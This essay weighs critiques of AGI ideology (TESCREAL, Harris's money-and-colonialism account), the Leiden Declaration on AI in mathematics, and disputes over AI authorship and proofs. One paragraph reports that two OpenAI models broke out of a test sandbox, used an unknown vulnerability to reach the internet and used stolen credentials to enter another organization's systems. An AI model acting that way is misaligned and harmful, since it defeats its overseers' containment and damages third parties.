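Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Émile Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, explained TESCREAL to general readers. Torres is a philosopher and a former longtermist. The two published their full argument, "The TESCREAL bundle", in the journal First Monday in 2024. The letters stand for:

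- Transhumanism, the project of using technology to take human bodies and minds beyond their present limits.
- Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism that organized in the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will soon transform the world beyond recognition.
- Cosmism, in its modern form a hope that humans will merge with their machines and spread through the universe.
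- Rationalism, the community around LessWrong, which studies how to reason better and has worried about AI for two decades.
- Effective Altruism, the attempt to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time.
- Longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a key moral priority today.

Gebru and Torres trace this bundle to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, which tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Their main link between the two is the biologist Julian Huxley, a president of the British Eugenics Society who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Later transhumanists gave up controlling who had children and instead favored technologies that individuals could choose for themselves. The Extropians ran a mailing list on which several founders of the later movements argued with one another. Gebru and Torres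 argue that AGI is the latest plan for producing superior beings, and that its promoters have inherited the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and intelligence.

The history Gebru and Torres describe is real, but it proves less than they want. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics in the service of eugenics, but people don't reject the correlation coefficient for that reason. Gebru and Torres also need to show that eugenic attitudes persist, and there is some evidence that they do. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to shape longtermism, included "dysgenic" pressures (the idea that the most gifted people have too few children) in a 2002 list of threats to humanity, although he thought they would act too slowly to matter. This counts against Bostrom, but it doesn't explain why an engineer at OpenAI wants to build AGI.

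Their account of extinction talk is more useful. It explains how both hope and fear can motivate people to build AGI. If AGI could bring abundance, very long lives and a galaxy-wide civilization, but could also go wrong, killing everyone and forfeiting that future, then it seems urgent that careful people build it before careless people do. The history of the companies gives this some support, since OpenAI's founders were afraid of what Google might do with AGI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety.

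Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on history. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task because they know what it is supposed to do. AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can write a test for it, and a promise of "safe AGI" has no clear meaning. They want researchers to build systems for specific purposes instead. Testers do already examine general models for particular kinds of dangerous behavior, but passing such tests doesn't show that a model is safe in every use.

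Ozy Brennan answered them in "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" (2024), published in the magazine Asterisk, objecting that the label lumps together people who disagree with one another and that Torres mistakes philosophers' thought experiments for plans. The disagreements are large. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who Torres notes called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a while, wants as few restrictions on AI as possible, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Many effective altruists work on neither cause. Even Crary (2023), a hostile critic, recalls in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that effective altruism began with poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms.

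If Andreessen and Yudkowsky both serve the race to AGI, it is hard to see how anyone in the TESCREAL bundle could count as opposing it. Gebru and Torres can reply that both men believe AGI is possible and would decide humanity's future, and that this belief makes the race look worth running. Their reply seems right about the effects of the belief, but it is a poor guide to what any given person wants.

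### Money or belief

Harris agrees with Gebru and Torres that nobody has properly defined AGI, that the industry is concentrating power in a few hands, and that people with little say are already being harmed by it. He explains these problems differently. In Boston Review he wrote that whatever name the companies choose for their goal, "its intrinsic worth is measured in money". Eugenics plays no part in his account, and the historical pattern he sees is colonialism.

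If the companies only want money, they should lose interest in AGI as soon as something else pays better, but if their leaders believe in it, some will carry on at a loss. OpenAI's history doesn't settle which explanation is right, since it began as a nonprofit and later sought profits. In 2026 Harris added to his own post a review of Hao's book by Ernest Davis, who thinks OpenAI abandoned its initial idealism with astonishing speed. Yet Davis also calls its working environment "messianic" and says that the leaders of powerful tech companies resemble empire builders both in their greed and in their conviction that they are bettering the world. A person can be greedy and still believe in AGI, which makes Harris's explanation incomplete but doesn't make it wrong.

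### Are the warnings advertising?

A critic could apply Harris's argument about trophies to alignment, though Harris doesn't do so in these pieces. A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. On this reading, talk of alignment is part of a myth the industry tells about itself.

Companies have given people reasons to think so. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and their companies then kept building AI. That November the British government held an AI Safety Summit. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, Ahmed (2023) complained that the summit's idea of safety left out people whom AI had already harmed, such as refugees who lost asylum claims because software mistranslated their testimony. She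 placed the alternative concern hundreds of years in the future. Her criticism of the neglect is fair, but many people who warn of extinction expect the danger within years or decades, so simply calling it remote doesn't answer them.

More recently, Fortune (2026) reported on a July letter about a possible slowdown in AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause". In his account, the companies want the option of slowing down at some point, with a third party's support. One could be cynical about this, because the companies give up nothing until they use the option. But a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals, so people who mean what they say would also want outside help.

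The reading fails as a general account, because many of the people who warn of extinction are trying to stop the companies. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that over 50,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. When the same organization gathered the executives' signatures in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, also signed. Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier to speak freely about the dangers of AI, which is hard to explain as an effort to sell the technology.

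Governments also study alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the summit that Ahmed criticized, tests companies' models and funds outside research on how to control them. It has ties to the industry, since Anthropic is one of the backers of its alignment fund, but its own scientists have no model to sell. Their work would be hard to explain if alignment were only a sales pitch.

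AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes a position that fits the evidence better. The organization works on present-day harms but also takes long-term risks seriously. It rejects AGI as the sole focus because highly capable models already need governing. It finds weaknesses in longtermism and Effective Altruism when applied to the social and political effects of AI, but does not conclude that the risks are imaginary.

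An incident from the summer of 2026 makes the division between present harms and alignment look rather artificial. Fortune reports that OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, found an unknown vulnerability that let them reach the open internet, and used stolen credentials to get into another organization's production systems. Alignment researchers worry about this kind of failure, and it also harmed an organization outside the company, as Harris would have expected.

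## The Leiden Declaration and the claim that AI is inevitable

In July 2026 Harris opened a Silicon Reckoner post with a newspaper column by Zoe Williams about Tony Blair, who used to describe globalization as inexorable as the weather. Williams added that neoliberals talked about the economy in the same way, as "a thing that happened to you". Harris hears his colleagues talk about AI like this, as if its advance happens to society and is not the result of decisions. He had graded mathematicians down for this inevitability claim after the 2023 workshop, and he was still objecting to it after the Philadelphia congress, because he sees a few rich and powerful people making the decisions.

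Mathematicians who accept the claim are often unenthusiastic about AI. At an algebraic geometry conference in Fort Collins, Colorado, in the summer of 2025, Harris learned that several colleagues had worked with AI companies, and that a few had helped design benchmarks to the companies' specifications. He asked them why. One wanted to see "how the sausage is made". Another called AI a bulldozer and thought it better to claim a perch on top than to stand in its path. In *More thoughts on benchmarks*, written that August, Harris named this attitude "progressive defeatism". The defeatist believes that nobody can prevent an unpleasant future, and that making peace with it offers the best hope of saving some of the profession's values. (He admits in a footnote that his colleagues may have hidden some real enthusiasm to avoid a harangue.)

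Harris quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, on what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco consensus", the belief that AGI will be widespread within three to six years and superintelligence will arrive within ten. People who invest in AI can help make such a forecast come true.

But calling AI's advance "inevitable" can mean that nobody is causing it, which is false, since companies raise the money, buy the chips and hire the staff. It can also mean that no individual mathematician can stop it, which is mostly true. The colleague who brought up the bulldozer knew that somebody was driving and only doubted that standing in front of it would help. Harris's remarks about weather don't address that doubt. Harris (2025) had titled a talk at the Joint Mathematics Meetings "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?", and to get past defeatism he needs some way for mathematicians to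 be among those who decide.

By July 2026 Harris sounded tempted by defeatism himself. Kevin Buzzard had written that doctoral students in his department were crazy not to pay for the best AI models, and that Harvard was already giving its mathematicians one for free. Harris responded with a story about the Mafia's control of the cheese on New York pizza. He had eaten the pizza for years without feeling guilty, because that was just how things were. Perhaps the same would happen in mathematics, he wrote, and "maybe that will be all right". It is hard to tell how much of this is ironic.

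### The MathInc dispute

The same post discusses MathInc, a company the New York Times had covered in June under the headline "They Spent Years on a Math Problem. Then They Were Scooped by A.I." As Harris retells the story, Jesse Han of MathInc was taken aback when mathematicians at a meeting of DARPA, the US military's research agency, did not applaud. Jeremy Avigad told Han that the company's behavior "wasn't good for math; it wasn't good for anybody". Han said that the "fear and Ludditivism" of the response had "hardened my resolve" to use AI to "formalize all of mathematics".

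Harris calls this piracy and compares Han to Al Capone. This is exaggerated, because anyone may prove or formalize a theorem that others are working on, and those who are beaten to it still have everything they had written. They do lose priority, and students lose a project to learn from. The philosopher Fenner Tanswell, whom Harris quotes, describes a worst case in which people can no longer contribute to collective projects because rival companies' agents quickly finish any public project. Mathematicians would then have a reason to keep their plans secret.

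The episode is good evidence against the comparison with weather. Han was announcing a decision, and he could have made a different one, such as asking the people already at work whether they wanted help.

### What the Declaration asks for

The Leiden Declaration came out of a week-long workshop on mechanization and mathematical research at Leiden's Lorentz Center in September 2025. About sixty people from ten countries attended, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. Sixteen of them, including Harris, formed a working group under Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology and drafted the declaration over the next eight months. Silicon Reckoner (2026) published the press release with a note from Harris saying that the authors' relations to AI were "extremely varied" and that they had discussed the scope of the text at length.

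They published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on June 2, 2026. Its second paragraph contradicts the inevitability claim directly: "Mathematicians have a choice about whether and how to adopt artificial intelligence". The authors then list five values of mathematical research and a threat to each. For example, mathematicians expect that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof, and dependence on commercial models threatens that. The press release summarizes what the authors want from each group:

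- Individual mathematicians should disclose their use of AI, take trouble over attribution, consider the ethical consequences of their work and withdraw from it if it does harm.
- Research organizations and journals should set policies on AI, and organizations should give researchers access to lawyers when they negotiate with companies.
- Governments should regulate the industry and invest in public alternatives to commercial tools.
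- Companies that collaborate with mathematicians should meet the standards of academic research.

The Leiden Declaration also warns that AI is drawing many areas of mathematics into warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage. A year earlier Harris, a co-author, had complained that reports on mathematicians' dealings with AI models ignored such harms.

The Leiden Declaration did not ask for a ban, which helps explain who supported it. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist who thinks about mathematics without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text, called it "wonderful". Buzzard and Avigad, two of Lean's best-known advocates, also praised it. Sorger (2026), the secretary general of the International Mathematical Union, announced the Union's endorsement in a letter to colleagues. More than 2,100 people had signed by June 11 and more than 3,300 by the end of July. A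 later count on the Declaration's *Signatories* page is 4,443.

The declaration's broad range of signers do not necessarily share Harris's view of the industry. All but one of the speakers on the congress's panel on AI for mathematics had signed, but he still heard them treat AI as a natural phenomenon. He says most signers probably agree with the text only "for the most part".

Some mathematicians want to go much further. In *News, rumors, gossip* Harris mentions Max Weinreich, who argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics, and Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech who wants a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems. Yet at the Utah conference where Harris was writing, he had lunch one day with four colleagues who all paid for AI services and used them in their research.

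Almost nobody from the large AI companies has signed the Declaration. Harris checked the signatories' affiliations on July 31 and found none at Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepMind appeared once, as the second affiliation of Jarod Alper, one of the Declaration's authors. Among smaller companies, Axiom Math had several signatories and Harmonic had one. Harris deduces that the industry is hostile to the Declaration, but some employees might not sign because they would need a manager's approval, and others might sign under a university affiliation. OpenAI has publicly taken the opposite position on one clause, which is better evidence of disagreement.

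### Falling blocks and the right to be an author

That clause asks mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship". The declaration states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (2026), Gowers explains why he has not signed, although he attended the workshop. He says that concrete disagreement is not the main reason, but he does object to this passage. If an AI read the literature, solved problems it found there and formalized its solutions so that nobody seriously doubted them, he argues, "there would be nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for". Tom Hales told Harris at the congress that he was withholding his signature on the same grounds.

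Harris replied in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* that authorship is a social convention, and a fairly recent one. His best examples come from the historian Peter Galison's work on particle physics. In 1988 the council of a detector collaboration at Stanford ruled that all its physicists would be listed as authors on its physics papers, but its engineers only on the first. In 1994 a collaboration at Fermilab required an author to work twelve hours a week. That number doesn't follow from the concept of an author, and Harris thinks mathematicians will have to settle the status of AI in the same way, by a political decision about what they value.

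He himself proposes that an author must intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he cites the Bhopal disaster, in which a Union Carbide tank leaked poisonous gas. Nobody blamed the tank in the decades courts spent deciding who was responsible.

The example of the blocks is too weak to support Harris's conclusion. The blocks produce the proof by luck and would produce rubbish if they fell again, whereas a model that solves one hard problem after another is not just lucky. Gowers could agree that producing a correct text is not enough to make something an author and still say that an AI is one. He and Harris would then disagree about whether an author needs intentions, and whether a model that works steadily towards a proof has any. Harris asks why an AI would intend to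 be a mathematician and not a TikTok influencer, but a student who works on whatever problem the supervisor suggests is still an author.

Separating discovery from authorship may help. In 1932, Carl Ludwig Siegel published a formula for computing the zeta function that he had found in Riemann's unpublished notes. Although Siegel wrote the paper, mathematicians call the result the Riemann–Siegel formula because Riemann had found it first. They could similarly credit a machine with a discovery without making it an author.

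Harris is right that the rules of authorship are a choice, but a rule can still mislead. On the day he published his post, OpenAI issued a statement arguing that a person who signs a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" misrepresents both what the machine did and what human intellectual work is. Harris responded to the statement in *Quick clarification on authorship*, repeating that the Declaration's position is political and not a deduction. But OpenAI's objection is about honesty, and it applies even if the rule is a political decision. If readers take a name on a paper to mean that the person did the work, a human name on a machine's proof will deceive them.

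### Five pages signed by Claude

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every linear operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether, similarly, every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space of the usual (separable) kind maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. The paper gives a counterexample. According to "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", a December 2026 post on the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

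This is close to the case Gowers imagined. A machine found the argument, and there is no serious doubt that the result is correct. It is less clear whether the model picked the problem. When Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann Hypothesis in August, Anthropic said that a staff member had set the challenge and that two of its mathematicians had studied and validated Claude's paper. Still, suggesting a famous problem is a small contribution compared with solving it, so by Gowers's standard most of the credit for the counterexample should go to Claude.

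Harris would ask whether Claude intended to be the author, and the byline doesn't show this. Anthropic posted the paper and could have put another name on it. It is also unclear what "Claude" refers to, and a reader who sees only that name on the subspace paper can't tell which system did the work. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher who published a paper written mostly with Claude's help, has compared the name to *Homo sapiens* because it describes a kind of agent, not an individual. He suggested that a byline might include the version of the model, the time and the user.

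The case for human responsibility is stronger than the argument about intention. Decades ago, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces on spaces more general than Hilbert space. If the new paper drew on their work without citing it, someone at Anthropic would have to correct it. A proof checker does not check references, and Harris says he knows of an "abusive failure to cite" in the paper that OpenAI released in the summer. So Gowers was too quick to conclude that people have nothing to be responsible for when a proof is formalized automatically. The fairest byline would probably credit Claude with the discovery and name the people responsible for the paper.

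Harris expects politics to settle the matter. That could mean lobbying journals' editorial boards, as someone suggested in a discussion on Silicon Reckoner. Most journals, as far as Harris knows, accept only human authors. But Anthropic didn't need a journal's permission to post a five-page paper under Claude's name, and if mathematicians get used to citing such papers, others may have made the decision for the editors.

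### Forbidding formalization

At the congress, Harris thought of a political act of his own. He would stipulate in his future articles that nobody may formalize them. He knew he could not enforce this, and compared his power to the Lenape people's power to enforce their treaty with William Penn, the founder of Pennsylvania. He wanted to show that "human decisions about the future of mathematics are at least conceivable".

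When Harris told Hales, Hales called it irresponsible. He argued that if mathematicians refused formalization, industry would eventually feel free to build bridges that collapse and airplanes that crash. Hales later explained that he had not meant bridges and airplanes literally, and mentioned notorious software bugs. Harris replied that such a prospect was remote and that he had always accepted formalization for checking software.

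Hales's chain of consequences is too long to be convincing, since an engineer who wants verified software does not need Harris's papers on number theory. Harris's own writing provides a better objection. "Knowledge Collapse" counts a reason as mathematics only if anyone can share it freely, and the Declaration Harris helped write defends independent verification. An author who forbids one way of checking a proof is sharing it only conditionally. The stipulation makes sense as a protest, but as a rule for everyone it would damage the openness Harris is trying to protect.

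### A laptop and a hundred lines of code

Harris had earlier offered a more practical answer to defeatism. In *No Unicorns*, a Silicon Reckoner post from February 2026, he argued that his colleagues were paralyzed by the belief that interesting AI mathematics requires a partnership with a trillion-dollar company. (A unicorn is a start-up worth more than a billion dollars.)

Harris's main example is a paper by Thomas Lanard and Alberto Mínguez in his own field. It concerns Aubert–Zelevinsky duality, which pairs up certain representations. A representation is a way for an abstract group to act on a space. Mathematicians already had an abstract definition of the duality, but Lanard and Mínguez wanted an explicit procedure that would take a representation's label, called its Langlands parameter, and produce the label of its partner. They built a database of examples and trained a neural network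 on it. The network helped them find patterns, from which they formed conjectures and eventually an algorithm. Mínguez told Harris that they did all this on a laptop, and that once the database exists, building and training the network takes fewer than 100 lines of code.

Harris also looked through a list of 100 papers that use machine learning for mathematical discovery, though he didn't read them all, and found that fewer than half involved collaboration with industry. This is good evidence that mathematicians can do such work by themselves, but they are less independent of industry than it looks. The 100 lines of code are so few because the rest is handled by PyTorch, a free software library that came from Facebook.

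His other example has become more complicated over time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who studies the equations of fluid flow, had told a workshop at Columbia that his latest joint work used no resources that his university lacked. The work concerned unstable singularities, points where a solution of the equations breaks down. Even then, Buckmaster had ties to the industry. A 2025 paper, *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, lists him alongside several researchers from Google DeepMind.

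By September he was involved in a dispute between two of the largest AI companies. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, had used large language models to make significant but unpublished progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. OpenAI says it heard rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, started work on September 1, and only later realized that the rumors were about Alpöge and Buckmaster.

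On September 8 OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster had announced his work with Alpöge twelve hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine. Scientific American reported his allegation that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of the method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denies having seen their work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). Nothing published so far proves either side right. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a mathematician who relies on a company's tool has to trust a possible competitor with unfinished ideas.

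Three days later, 25 Fields medalists published their own declaration. Tao (2026), one of the group, opened it to other signatories on the model of the Leiden Declaration. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026) that they complained of a "severe misalignment" between the tech industry and mathematics. In August Harris had passed on a rumor that a second declaration was coming.

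The Navier–Stokes affair supports Harris's view that people are making the decisions. According to Live Science, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, which someone had to decide to do. But the company also says it was responding to rumors that someone else had succeeded. Each laboratory can tell itself that its rivals leave it no choice. A few powerful people may be making the decisions, as Harris says, without any one of them feeling able to stop, so naming them is not enough to change the outcome.

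On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Both proofs have computer-checkable versions, and Terence Tao discussed them in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026). Buckmaster had kept his university post but was now working with an AI company's mathematician and with large language models.

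The narrow claim of *No Unicorns* still holds, since Lanard and Mínguez's laptop is as useful as it was, but Harris's larger suggestion, that trillion-dollar investments were likely to leave research mathematics "indifferent", does not. In the same post he quoted Daniel Litt's reply to an interviewer who had asked why mathematicians were not all trying to join the big laboratories for their computing power. Litt said that the models' capabilities were "not really there yet". That answer no longer holds. A mathematician who wants the strongest models without relying on the companies behind them would now need something like the public alternatives that the Declaration asked governments to fund.
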